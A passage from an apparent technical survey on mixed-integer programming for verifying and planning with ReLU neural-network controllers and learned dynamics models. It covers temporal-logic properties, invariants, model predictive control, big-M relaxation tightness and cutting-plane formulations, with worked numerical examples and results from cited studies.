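The big-M constants must also account for the disturbances, or the program may exclude trajectories that can occur. The controller's constraint at step 1, p_1 ≤ x_1 + 0.5(1 − s_1), is valid only if x_1 never falls below −0.5. Since x_1 can now be −0.6, the constant must increase to 0.6.

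The reach property in Akinwande and colleagues requires, for each start, a single step at which the trajectories for all possible disturbances are in the target. The program with free disturbances proves only that each trajectory enters the target at some step, which may differ between trajectories. An engineer needs the stronger property if something else has to happen at a known time, and otherwise the weaker one is enough.

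In the VerticalCAS model, the uncertainty is the pilot's acceleration, which for some advisories can be anything between g/4 and g/3. Akintunde and colleagues replaced this interval with three values. Their proofs cover those three accelerations but not the ones in between. A free real variable could cover the whole interval, since the acceleration enters the equations of motion linearly.

### Longer specifications

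Reach-avoid is one of many properties that combine conditions at different times. Another is "reach a charging station within ten steps and stay there for five". Linear temporal logic provides a notation for them, with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". If every operator has a time limit, a formula reduces to a finite combination, using "and", "or" and "not", of linear inequalities on the states at particular steps. Reach-avoid becomes

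A trajectory satisfies a reach-avoid property over a horizon of T steps if (target at step 0) or (safe at 0 and target at 1) or … or (safe at 0, …, T − 1 and target at T).

The MILP can express the negation with the same kinds of binary variables as above. Hosseini and colleagues use this reduction to prove that checking any such bounded formula is decidable, meaning that an algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

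Signal temporal logic also assigns each trajectory a number, called its robustness. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it doesn't, as *Neural Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Encoder-Decoder Structured Networks* (2022) explains. For example, the robustness of x ≤ 3 is 3 − x. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the robustness of their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. ReLUs can compute maxima and minima, so a few extra ReLU layers on top of the unrolled loop can compute the robustness of the whole formula. Hashemi and colleagues proposed this kind of encoding in 2023 for loops with neural plants.

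The solver then minimizes the robustness over all initial states. A positive minimum proves the property. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns the worst violation. A minimum of zero does not settle whether the property holds. This happens in the running example, where the trajectory from x_0 = 2 lands on the boundary of the target.

### Beyond the horizon

A proof for T steps does not cover later steps. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can determine what happens over all later steps for every loop, even when the plant only copies the control input into the next state and there is a single starting state.

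Their proof turns a ReLU controller into a simple computer, called a two-counter machine. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. The state of the loop consists of the current line number and the two counters, and the controller carries out one instruction per time step. To do so it must recognize which line it is on. For whole numbers p and ℓ, the expression

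ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ))

is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ says "add 1 to the first counter", the network adds this number to that counter. The loop reaches the line number of the stop instruction exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Six hidden layers are enough for the controller.

If an unsafe state is reachable, solving the MILPs for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on will in principle eventually find a trajectory to it, but if none is reachable, the search never ends. Although the general problem is undecidable, it may still be possible to prove that a particular loop is safe, and Hosseini and colleagues use two well-known techniques to look for such a proof.

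A lasso is a trajectory that returns to a state it has already visited. The system must then repeat the same cycle forever if there are no disturbances, and can do so if the same disturbances recur. A trajectory that misses the target at every step before the repeat and then keeps cycling never reaches it. This refutes the claim that every trajectory eventually enters the target, which a finite unrolling alone cannot do. The MILP encodes such a lasso with "miss" constraints at every step and an equation x_t = x_j for some earlier step j. In the running example, x_0 = −0.25 gives x_1 = −0.25, so a one-step lasso shows that some trajectories never get closer to zero than 0.25. For controllers with memory, like those of Hosseini and colleagues, the memory must repeat as well.

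The equation must hold within one trajectory. The algorithm printed in the paper instead tests whether the set of states reachable at step t overlaps the set at an earlier step, which is not sufficient. For example, a loop that starts between 1 and 2 and halves its state at each step can be in state 1 at step 0, if it starts at 1, or at step 1, if it starts at 2. No trajectory repeats a state, and all of them eventually fall below 0.1, but the overlap test would wrongly report a violation of that property. Lasso search can also fail to find real violations, because a trajectory can miss the target forever without repeating a state.

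Proving that the loop never enters the unsafe set requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every initial state and that the loop cannot leave in one step. If this set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues search for such a set in two ways. The first collects the states reachable at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on until a step adds nothing new. The second starts with the entire state space and applies the loop repeatedly until all the states that remain possible are safe.

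In the running example, the interval [−0.5, 0] is invariant from step 1 onward. Every start moves into it in one step, and 0 and all negative states then stay where they are. Two one-step programs can check these facts, which together prove that x ≥ 1 is unreachable at every step after the first, not just at step 2.

Hosseini and colleagues applied the invariant search to Cart Pole, where a cart must balance a pole. They checked whether the pole always stays within a given angle of vertical and the cart always stays within one unit of the center. They trained three recurrent controllers and tried angle limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees. For the controller with two layers of 16 neurons, they proved all four properties, each in under 12 seconds. The controller with a single layer of 16 violated all four, and the search found each counterexample in under three seconds. For the controller with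 a single layer of 32, the search found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds at 6 and 18 degrees. These timeouts are odd, because a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so the first proof already implies the other two properties.

In the Pendulum task, the property to check was that the pendulum eventually swings to within a given distance of its highest point. Unrolling the system for T steps can prove this for all time, because later steps don't matter if every trajectory reaches the target within T steps. Refuting it requires a lasso, a trajectory that enters a loop without ever reaching the target. The search went up to 20 steps. Runs took between 32 and 183 seconds for a controller with 10 recurrent neurons, and between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For a controller with two layers of 10 neurons, only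 the run with the loosest target finished, after 8,626 seconds. Faster bound propagation settled none of the cases on its own. The smallest controller was the quickest to analyze but performed worst at the task.

Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in both systems' equations with piecewise-linear approximations. The "forever" guarantee therefore applies to the approximate plant, and a small error at each step could take the real plant out of the invariant. If the size of this error is known, an engineer can treat it as a disturbance and look for an invariant that allows for it. In the running example, [−0.5, 0] is no longer invariant once disturbances of up to 0.1 are possible, but [−0.6, 0.1] is.

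## Choosing inputs with a learned model

To plan with the learned model, we remove the controller network, set the starting state to the measured state x̂ and let the solver choose the inputs:

minimize c(x_1, u_0) + c(x_2, u_1) + … + c(x_T, u_{T−1})

subject to x_0 = x̂ and, for t = 0, …, T − 1,

x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t)

u_min ≤ u_t ≤ u_max

x_min ≤ x_{t+1} ≤ x_max

Only the dynamics network has to be encoded, so the program has at most N_g · T binary variables. The solver returns inputs for all T steps, but MPC applies only the first, u_0, then measures the new state and solves again.

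State limits can leave the program without a solution. For example, with a horizon of five steps, the program permits full speed toward a wall six steps away, and one step later every plan may hit the wall. A common remedy is to require that x_T lie in a terminal set, from which a simple backup controller can respect the limits forever. *Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems modelled by deep neural networks* (Lan, 2024) constructs such a set for a pendulum by treating variations in the network's output as a disturbance. Loose bounds on that output shrink the set, which rules out some usable plans.

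Another remedy is to replace hard state limits with penalties. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Neural Network-Constrained Optimization*, Favaro, Toubeau and colleagues (2025) plan the next day's heating and cooling for a five-zone office building. They replace the hard temperature limits with a penalty for missing the target temperature, weighted by how many people are in the zone. A cold night then increases the penalty instead of making the problem infeasible.

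### Linear and quadratic costs

An absolute value in the cost needs no binary variable. To penalize |x − r|, we add a variable e with

e ≥ x − r

e ≥ r − x

and put e in the objective. Minimizing pushes e down to the larger of the two right-hand sides, which is |x − r|. A penalty for exceeding a limit h, max(0, x − h), works the same way with e ≥ 0 and e ≥ x − h. The reservoir task of Wu and colleagues uses both kinds. Each unit of distance from the middle of a reservoir's safe range costs 0.1, each unit below the range costs another 100, and each unit above it costs another 5.

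The trick works only if the objective minimizes e. If the objective instead rewards distance from an obstacle, the solver will increase e without limit, so the absolute value needs a binary variable, as a neuron does.

Many controllers square the deviation instead, so that one large error is penalized more than several small ones with the same total. A finite set of linear inequalities cannot represent a square exactly, but the square can stay in the objective while the constraints remain linear, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Branch and bound still works, but each relaxation is now a convex quadratic program, which solvers can also handle efficiently.

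### A plan for the running example

Without its controller, the plant in the running example is

x_{t+1} = ReLU(x_t + u_t + 0.5) − 0.5.

Let the state start at −1 and each input lie between −1 and 1. The goal is to bring the state close to 1 over two steps, with the cost |x_1 − 1| + |x_2 − 1|. The program is:

Objective: minimize e_1 + e_2

Costs: e_1 ≥ x_1 − 1, e_1 ≥ 1 − x_1, e_2 ≥ x_2 − 1, e_2 ≥ 1 − x_2

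Inputs: −1 ≤ u_0 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ u_1 ≤ 1

Step 0: z_0 = −1 + u_0 + 0.5, q_0 ≥ z_0, q_0 ≥ 0, q_0 ≤ 0.5r_0, q_0 ≤ z_0 + 1.5(1 − r_0), x_1 = q_0 − 0.5

Step 1: z_1 = x_1 + u_1 + 0.5, q_1 ≥ z_1, q_1 ≥ 0, q_1 ≤ 1.5r_1, q_1 ≤ z_1 + 1(1 − r_1), x_2 = q_1 − 0.5

Binaries: r_0 and r_1 are each 0 or 1

The optimal plan is u_0 = u_1 = 1, which takes the state from −1 to 0 and then to 1, with an objective value of 1. No plan can achieve a lower value, because q_0 is at most 0.5, so x_1 is at most 0 and the first term is at least 1. Solving the linear relaxation gives this plan with both binaries equal to 1, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

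Gradient descent can miss the optimum, for example when it starts at u_0 = 0 and u_1 = 0.1. The first pre-activation is then −0.5, so the neuron is inactive and x_1 = −0.5. Every u_0 below 0.5 gives the same x_1, so the gradient with respect to u_0 is zero. The second neuron is active, so descent raises u_1 to its limit of 1. This gives x_2 = 0.5 and a total cost of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which small steps cannot reduce.

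Random restarts make descent more likely to reach the optimum. In this example, descent with small steps reaches it from any start with u_0 above 0.5 and u_1 above −0.5. A uniformly random start meets both conditions with probability 3/16, so at least one of twenty starts succeeds about 98% of the time. Restarts don't provide a lower bound on the cost, however, so an engineer whose best plan so far has cost 2 can't tell whether a plan with cost 1 exists.

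### HD-MILP-Plan against simpler planners

Say and colleagues named their planner HD-MILP-Plan, for Hybrid Deep MILP Planner. A follow-up by Wu and colleagues compared it with a gradient-based planner and with rules written by hand for each of the three tasks: the reservoirs, the heated building and the vehicle that slips near the center of its map. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* later built on the same program.

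They tried between 8 and 128 neurons per layer and kept the most accurate network for each task. These networks had one hidden layer for the reservoirs and the building, and two for the vehicle. The standard tests had three or four reservoirs, three or six rooms, and maps of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 units, with horizons of 8 to 20 steps. The MILP solver, CPLEX, ran on a laptop with a total time limit of one hour per problem.

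The gradient planner, TF-Plan, unrolls the same network and adjusts all the inputs at once by gradient descent. It starts from many random plans in parallel on a graphics processor and keeps the best result. After each update it clips the inputs to their allowed range, but it does not enforce limits on the states or a required final state. HD-MILP-Plan can include both as constraints.

On 10 of the 12 standard problems, both planners did significantly better than the handwritten rules. The rule for reservoirs releases water above a preset level, and HD-MILP-Plan's total reward was 15% higher on average. In the three-room building, a thermostat rule did about as well as either planner. With six rooms the planners did better, because the rule ignores heat flow between rooms. The vehicle's rule steers it straight toward the goal through the slippery center, and it runs out of steps, while both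 planners found routes around the center.

TF-Plan's plans were generally worse than the MILP optimum but better than those from a MILP solver stopped at a 20% optimality gap. TF-Plan was much faster on the vehicle tasks, about as fast on the building tasks and slightly slower on the reservoir tasks. Exact optimization therefore improved only modestly on a well-run gradient search in these tasks.

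HD-MILP-Plan had the best score on two of three larger problems, one with ten reservoirs and one with a 60-room building. The network modeling the building had 256 neurons in its hidden layer, but the horizon was only two steps, so the neurons needed at most 512 binaries. The third problem was a large vehicle task with 20 steps and a network with two hidden layers. The solver sometimes found no feasible plan for it, in which case the planner took no action, and HD-MILP-Plan scored poorly. TF-Plan beat the handwritten rule on all three problems.

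A feasible plan is often easy to construct, even when the solver fails to find one. Simulating the network on any allowed input sequence gives values for all the variables, and these form a feasible solution unless the trajectory violates a state limit or misses a required goal. Giving the solver such a plan at the start would often avoid the fallback.

### When the optimizer exploits model error

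With four reservoirs, TF-Plan did better than HD-MILP-Plan, although HD-MILP-Plan optimizes the learned model exactly. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to errors in the network. HD-MILP-Plan spread water across several reservoirs to earn a higher predicted reward, but in the simulated plant the same inputs pushed the water past a safety threshold and incurred the penalty. Replanning after every step did not prevent this.

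An exact optimizer is especially exposed to such errors. Suppose a thousand plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions are off by up to 2 in either direction. The solver picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, perhaps 8.1, which is the plan whose cost the model underestimates most. The cost function adds to the problem because a plan may take a reservoir right to the edge of its safe range, where the model predicts no penalty but even a small prediction error can lead to a large one.

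For the office building, Favaro and colleagues first trained networks in the usual way, to predict temperatures accurately, and then used them for planning. With five ReLUs, the plans had a predicted electricity cost of $21.0 per day, but the simulated building used $42.4 worth. With ten ReLUs, the figures were $20.7 and $41.6. The gap could arise because the optimizer selects plans for which the network's errors are optimistic, but a network that underestimates the cost of every plan would also produce a gap in this direction.

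They then trained the five-ReLU network further, this time on the outcomes of its plans in the simulator. This made the optimizer's cost predictions more accurate but did not improve its decisions. The error in the predicted cost fell from $21.3 to $2.2, while the electricity bill barely changed, at $41.1, and the penalty for uncomfortable temperatures rose from $17 to $34. Their headline score improved from 513 to 80 only because it includes the squared error of the cost forecast.

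A more direct defence is a trust region, which constrains the plan to stay close to states and inputs in the training data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) suggest this for MILP planners in *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*, although their main idea is to remove most of the network's ReLUs. They also expect a simpler network to make smaller errors far from the data.

Their encoding already contains a crude trust region. They obtain the bounds l and u for each neuron by passing recorded data through the network, so a plan that pushes a pre-activation outside its recorded range may be infeasible. For a planner, the only drawback is that the bounds may exclude a better plan, but Favaro and colleagues reject such bounds because they think physical limits, not the training data, should determine which plans are allowed. That is reasonable if the network is accurate everywhere,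 but the reservoir case shows the risk if it isn't.

### A safety constraint on every step

State limits in the program apply only to steps within the horizon. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu use a one-step horizon and add a constraint meant to keep the system safe at all later steps. Their method, MIND-SIS, combines a mixed-integer program with a search for such a constraint.

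The constraint uses a safety index φ, a function of the state that is zero or negative when the state counts as safe. At each step the program is

minimize the distance from x_1 to a reference state

subject to x_1 = g(x_0, u_0), the input limits, and

φ(x_1) ≤ max(0, φ(x_0) − γΔt),

where Δt is the length of a time step and γ is a positive constant. A safe system has to stay safe, and an unsafe one has to reduce φ by at least γΔt or return to the safe set. Since x_0 is known, the right-hand side is just a number. The left-hand side is usually curved, so they replace φ with its linear approximation at x_0 and add a safety margin to cover the error. Measuring the distance by absolute values gives a MILP, and squaring it gives an MIQP.

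The obvious index for avoiding an obstacle is φ_0 = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min the smallest distance allowed. But a vehicle can be far enough away and still moving too fast to stop. At some later step no allowed input satisfies the constraint. Wei and Liu therefore use an index that also depends on ḋ, the rate at which the distance changes:

φ = d_min^a − d^a − bḋ + β.

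A fast approach makes ḋ strongly negative and raises φ, so the constraint forces the vehicle to brake earlier. An evolutionary search adjusted a, b and β until each of 40,000 states sampled around an obstacle had an allowed input that satisfied the constraint. This result extends to the states between the samples only if the samples are dense enough, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

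The test system was a vehicle with four state variables and two inputs. On 100 random obstacle tasks, the distance-only index led to a violation every time, because the chosen starting states made a violation unavoidable with that index. A hand-tuned index had no violations, but in 11% of the tasks the vehicle reached a state with no permitted input. The learned index avoided both problems in all 100 tasks. In another 100 tasks, the vehicle had to follow a target at a safe distance. The learned index succeeded in all of them, the hand-tuned index in 82 and the distance-only index in 43.

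These rates describe the learned model, not a physical vehicle. Wei and Liu simulated every trajectory with the dynamics network itself to exclude model error, and they state that the inputs may be unsafe for the true dynamics.

In their tests without the safety constraint, the optimizer took 0.36 seconds on average to solve one step for a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and 0.84 seconds for two layers of 100. Three layers of 50 took 1.24 seconds, although that network has fewer neurons than the second. The tracking error was below 10^−8 in each case. Zero error was possible because the same networks had generated the reference trajectories. Ipopt, a standard nonlinear solver, needed only about 0.03 seconds but got stuck in poor local optima. Trying 100,000 random inputs took between 2 and 10 seconds and left an error of 0.012.

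### Warm starts, time limits and optimality gaps

MPC solves almost the same program at every step, so most of the previous solution is reusable. The simplest warm start drops the input just applied, shifts the others forward and adds a new one at the end. Simulating the network with these inputs then gives the states and binaries.

In the running example, the first input takes the state from −1 to 0. The shifted plan starts with u = 1, and we can add 0 as the new last input. The predicted states are then 1 and 1, with a cost of 0, so this plan is optimal. If a disturbance instead leaves the state at −0.2, the same inputs give 0.8 and 0.8, with a cost of 0.4. The best plan has a cost of 0.2, so the warm start is no longer optimal, but the solver can immediately discard any branch whose relaxation has a cost of 0.4 or more.

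A good first plan doesn't shorten the proof that no better plan exists, so *Warm Start of Mixed-Integer Programs for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Systems* (2019) also reuses the search tree. When the solver finishes, its remaining branches together cover all combinations of binaries, and each has a lower bound on its cost. The method shifts these branches forward by one time step and derives new lower bounds from the old relaxations. The new bounds are valid even if the plant did not move as predicted. As the horizon grows, the work for each new solve approaches that of a one-step problem. The systems in that paper switch between modes and contain no neural network, but an unrolled ReLU network has a similar repeating structure.

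The first solve has no earlier solution to start from. For large models, Liu and colleagues suggest running random sampling or gradient descent first, then having the MILP solver improve the result. This combines a quick search with a solver that can make progress where the gradient is zero.

If time is short, the solver can stop before proving a plan optimal. It tracks the objective value C of the best plan so far and a lower bound B on the objective value of every plan, and the relative gap is (C − B)/C. At a gap of 20%, if the best plan so far has an objective value of 100, the optimum is between 80 and 100. Wu and colleagues use this rule in their 20% runs. Both C and B are computed with the learned model, so closing the last few percent of the gap may not help if the model's errors are larger.

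A fixed time limit gives no such guarantee on quality, but it keeps the controller on schedule. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an MPC for a building with one binary per time step and no ReLU model. The controller runs the solver up to three times per control step, with a limit of 2 seconds each, and uses the best plan available at the limit. The slowest control step took 6.3 seconds, well within the 15 minutes between decisions. The controller still needs a fallback when the solver returns no plan, and the previous plan, shifted forward in time, is a natural choice if it satisfies the constraints.

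### What runs in real time

The time between control inputs limits how large a model can be. For a pendulum with a control step of 0.1 seconds, Lan measured the longest solve in each run, using the solver Gurobi on a 16-core processor. With one hidden layer and a one-step horizon, the exact program met the deadline with 50 neurons but not with 100. The 50-neuron network also met it with a two-step horizon, but not with three steps. With 10 neurons per layer and one step, the program met the deadline with two hidden layers but not with four. The largest of these programs that ran in time therefore had at most 100 binaries.

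Lan also solved the linear relaxation without branching, which always met the deadline. The simplest version missed the target angle by more as the network grew. Adding a penalty on the difference between the network's relaxed output and its steady-state value reduced the error to almost zero. In the test, the pendulum had to settle at one fixed angle, and this kind of penalty suits that task better than one where the plan has to pass through many different states.

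Inputs chosen with the relaxation can also violate state limits, although Lan argues that inputs that satisfy the limits in the relaxed program also satisfy them in the original one. The relaxed program accepts an input if any of the outputs it allows for that input satisfies the limits, but the network may produce a different output. In the running example, suppose x_0 = −1 and the goal is to minimize |u_0| subject to x_1 ≥ −0.3. The relaxation allows x_1 to be as high as −0.25 for u_0 = 0, so the relaxed program returns u_0 = 0, and the plant moves to x_1 = −0.5. The exact program returns u_0 = 0.7.

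Slower plants allow more time, though the networks in recent work are still small. Favaro and colleagues' day-ahead planner used a single hidden layer with 2, 5 or 10 ReLUs. Planning and simulating ten days took one to eight minutes with 2 ReLUs, one to nine minutes with 5, and 45 to 60 minutes with 10, depending on how the network was trained. A few minutes per plan is acceptable for a schedule made once a day, but it was too slow for training on simulated outcomes, which requires solving the program many times. They could not complete this training for the 10-ReLU network within 24 hours.

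Results from outside control are similar. *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026) tested Gurobi's tool for embedding ReLU networks on a power-system problem. In one set of tests, the solver took 2 seconds at a width of 20 but reached the one-hour limit at widths of 80, 200 and 400. In another set, it reached the limit only at 400. There is therefore no fixed number of neurons at which the exact method becomes too slow, so engineers have to time it on their own network.

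A controller can respond faster if it does part of the work before the measurement arrives. The method in *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations* (Nurkanović, 2026) first solves a relaxation at the predicted next state and uses it to build a simpler mixed-integer program, which is all that remains to be solved after the measurement. The method also fixes or relaxes the integer variables late in the horizon, while the first input still satisfies all integer requirements. In a data center cooling example, it cut the average delay by 94% compared with a leading solver, and total cost differed by less than 1%. The integers there represent discrete control decisions. If they represented neurons, relaxing the later ones would make the later predicted states inexact.

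Nearly all the computation can also be done in advance. Katz, Pappas and colleagues, in *The Integration of Explicit MPC and ReLU based Neural Networks*, combine a ReLU model with explicit MPC, which solves the program beforehand for a range of states and stores the best input as a piecewise-linear function of the state. The controller then only looks up the right piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the horizon. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, study ReLU networks that imitate an MPC for a linear plant, so that a single pass through the network replaces the optimization.

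## How loose big-M constants weaken the program

The four inequalities for a ReLU are exact with any valid constants once its binary variable is fixed at 0 or 1. However, larger constants let a neuron's output rise further above its true value in the linear relaxations that branch and bound uses, so the solver has to search more branches.

### The relaxation of one ReLU

Relaxing s doesn't change a ≥ z or a ≥ 0, because neither contains s. It does affect the two upper limits:

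a ≤ u·s

a ≤ z − l(1 − s)

As s increases, the first limit rises and the second falls. To eliminate s, multiply the first inequality by −l and the second by u, which are both positive when l < 0 < u, and add the results. The terms in s cancel:

(u − l)a ≤ u(z − l)

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The output can reach this limit when s = (z − l)/(u − l), where the two original limits are equal.

The limit, plotted against z, is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). If l and u are exact, these points are the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the line closes off a triangle whose third corner is the origin. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that this triangle is the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. No other linear inequalities in z and a can give a tighter relaxation with the same l and u.

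If a single number M replaces both u and −l, the limit becomes

a ≤ M(z + M)/(2M) = (z + M)/2.

At z = 0 the neuron should output 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to M/2, or up to −ul/(u − l) with separate lower and upper constants l and u. If the pre-activation z always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, exact constants allow an output of up to 0.25 at z = 0, while M = 10 allows up to 5. Tightening either constant lowers the relaxation's upper bound on the output, so one good constant helps even if the other is poor.

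### One step with three sets of constants

In the running example, the largest possible x_1 is 0. How close the relaxation comes to this depends on the constants for the dynamics neuron, whose pre-activation is z_0 = x_0 − p_0 + 0.5. As in the safety check, p_0 ≥ x_0 keeps z_0 at or below 0.5, even in the relaxation. The upper limit on q_0 rises with z_0, so we set z_0 = 0.5 and use x_1 = q_0 − 0.5:

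Tight constants (l = −0.5, u = 0.5): q_0 ≤ 0.5(0.5 + 0.5)/1 = 0.5, so x_1 ≤ 0

Interval constants (l = −2.5, u = 2.5): q_0 ≤ 2.5(0.5 + 2.5)/5 = 1.5, so x_1 ≤ 1.0

M = 10: q_0 ≤ (0.5 + 10)/2 = 5.25, so x_1 ≤ 4.75

The tight constants are the true range of z_0, because x_0 − p_0 equals x_0 when the state is negative and 0 otherwise. The original program uses interval constants, which are sums of extremes. These are looser because they allow for x_0 = 2 together with u_0 = 0, although the controller outputs −2 in that state.

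Suppose the states x ≥ 0.5 are unsafe. With tight constants the relaxation is infeasible, which proves safety without branching. With the interval constants or M = 10, the solver has to branch on r_0. If the unsafe states are instead x ≥ 3, the interval constants also make the relaxation infeasible, but M = 10 still doesn't.

A single branching on r_0 is no great burden. The trouble in a larger program is that fixing one binary removes the excess of only one neuron. Suppose a safety property holds with a margin of 1, and each of 20 neurons can push the relaxed value up by 0.04. The total excess is 0.8, so the relaxation proves the property at once. If each neuron can add 0.25 instead, the solver must fix 17 of them before the other three add up to less than 1, which can take 2^17 = 131,072 branches. (This is a rough picture, since in a real network the excess at one neuron depends on the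 others.)

A loose relaxation causes the same problem in planning. It underestimates the cost of the plans in a branch, so the solver may have found the optimal plan and still be unable to rule out the others.

### From one step to the next

Since x_1 is the input to the second step, looseness at the first step affects the second, in two ways.

Loose big-M constants can keep binaries in the program that exact bounds would remove. The true range of x_1 is −0.5 to 0, so the controller's neuron is never active at step 1, and the dynamics neuron's pre-activation, x_1 + 0.5, is never negative. Both neurons are therefore stable, and exact bounds would remove their binaries. Interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 2 for x_1, which leaves both neurons undecided.

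The other is through the relaxed values themselves. In the running example the controller happens to block this, because p_1 ≥ x_1 keeps z_1 at or below 0.5 however large x_1 becomes. With M = 10, the bound on x_2 is therefore 4.75 again. But suppose we switch the controller off, so that u_t = 0. The relaxation then gives

x_{t+1} ≤ (x_t + 0.5 + 10)/2 − 0.5 = x_t/2 + 4.75.

Starting from x_0 = 2, the bounds for the next three steps are 5.75, 7.625 and about 8.56, while the true maximum stays at 2. The bounds level off below 9.5 only because the constant M caps q_t at 10. If each step's constants are computed from the previous step's range, the bounds may grow without limit.

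Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured this effect on a linear plant with four state variables, unrolled for four steps. They bounded the final state in a random direction for 100 trained controllers of each of two shapes. For controllers with six layers of ten neurons, the average gap between the relaxation and the true optimum was about 2.2 million percent with interval constants and 40% with exact ones. For controllers with the same 60 neurons in a single layer, the gaps were about 15,000% and 25%. Depth therefore matters much more than the number of neurons, and a learned plant would add layers at every step.

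### Why the triangle isn't enough for several inputs

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron if we know only the range of z. But z is a weighted sum of inputs that each have their own bounds, and the big-M inequalities depend on those inputs only through the sum.

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give a small example. A neuron has two inputs, v_1 and v_2, each between 0 and 1, and its pre-activation is z = v_1 + v_2 − 1.5. The exact bounds are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5. At v_1 = 1, v_2 = 0, the pre-activation is −0.5 and the output should be 0, but the triangle allows

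a ≤ 0.5(−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25.

At v_1 = v_2 = 0.5, where z is also −0.5, a convex relaxation has to allow a = 0.25, because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. The point (1, 0) is a corner of the input box, so it isn't a mixture of other points in the box, and a relaxation that took the inputs into account could require a = 0 there.

The relaxation error has no upper limit, even when l and u are exact. Consider a neuron that sums k inputs (k even), each between −γ and γ. When half the inputs are γ and the other half are −γ, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to γk/2. With two inputs the error can therefore reach γ, which can be arbitrarily large.

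### A copy of the inputs for every neuron

The extended formulation removes this error by splitting the input vector v into a part for the active case and a part for the inactive case. If L and U are the bounds on the inputs, the constraints are:

v = v_on + v_off

L·s ≤ v_on ≤ U·s

L(1 − s) ≤ v_off ≤ U(1 − s)

a = w·v_on + b·s, a ≥ 0

w·v_off + b(1 − s) ≤ 0

When s = 1, the third line forces v_off to zero, so v_on = v and a equals the pre-activation, which must be nonnegative. When s = 0, v_on and a are both zero, and the pre-activation can't be positive. When s is fractional, v_on and v_off describe a mixture of an active and an inactive point, both inside the box.

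At the corner (1, 0) of the example, the second input is 0, so both of its parts are 0. The first input is 1, and its parts can't exceed s and 1 − s, so they must equal these bounds. The output is then a = s − 1.5s = −0.5s. Since a can't be negative, s = 0 and a = 0, which is the correct output.

This is the tightest possible relaxation of one neuron over a box of inputs, but it makes the program much larger because each neuron needs its own copy of all its inputs at every time step (one of the two parts is enough, since the first line gives the other). A controller with four state variables as inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons needs 50·4 + 50·50 = 2,700 extra continuous variables per step, or 27,000 over ten steps. The number of binaries stays the same. Anderson and colleagues add that formulations of this type tend to do worse in branch and bound than their tightness suggests,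 probably because their structure makes the linear programs harder for the simplex method.

In the running example, the extended formulation wouldn't help. The dynamics neuron has inputs x_0, between −1 and 2, and p_0, between 0 and 2. At the corner x_0 = 2, p_0 = 0 of this box, q_0 would be 2.5, and at the opposite corner, x_0 = −1, p_0 = 2, it would be 0. Averaging the two corners with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives x_0 = p_0 = 0.8 and q_0 = 1.5, so the bound on x_1 is still 1.0. The box contains both corners even though the loop can't reach either. Tight constants do better here because they account for how p_0 depends on x_0.

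Huchette and colleagues note that combining the tightest possible formulations of individual neurons doesn't usually give a tight formulation of the whole network. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can be tighter, but they quickly become unmanageably large.

### Cutting planes instead of copies

Anderson and colleagues also found a formulation that is just as tight and has no extra variables. For a neuron with k inputs it has one inequality for every subset I of the inputs. If all the weights are positive, the inequality is

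a ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i(v_i − L_i(1 − s)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·U_i)s.

For an input with a negative weight, L_i and U_i are swapped. The empty subset gives a ≤ u·s, and the subset of all inputs gives a ≤ z − l(1 − s), where l and u are the bounds from interval arithmetic. The big-M formulation therefore uses only two of the 2^k inequalities.

In the two-input example, the subset containing only v_2 gives a ≤ v_2 − 0.5s. Adding this to a ≤ 0.5s gives a ≤ 0.5v_2, which forces a = 0 at the corner (1, 0).

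A neuron with 50 inputs has 2^50 inequalities, so the solver adds them only as needed. It starts from the big-M formulation, solves the relaxation and looks for an inequality that the solution violates. Input i contributes w_i(v_i − L_i(1 − s)) to the right-hand side if it belongs to I, and w_i·U_i·s otherwise. Choosing the smaller term for each input gives the most violated inequality, so the search takes k comparisons. The solver adds that inequality as a cut and solves again.

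They compared the three approaches on 100 robustness checks of a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, with a limit of 30 minutes per check. The geometric mean time was 174 seconds for big-M with the new cuts, 890 for the extended formulation and 1,233 for plain big-M, which used only the solver's standard cuts. They then trained a second network with a penalty on large weights, which made 73% of its ReLUs stable instead of 28%. The times on this network were 9 seconds for big-M with the new cuts, 435 for plain big-M and 1,120 for the extended formulation, which was slower than plain big-M despite its tighter relaxation.

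### Grouping the inputs

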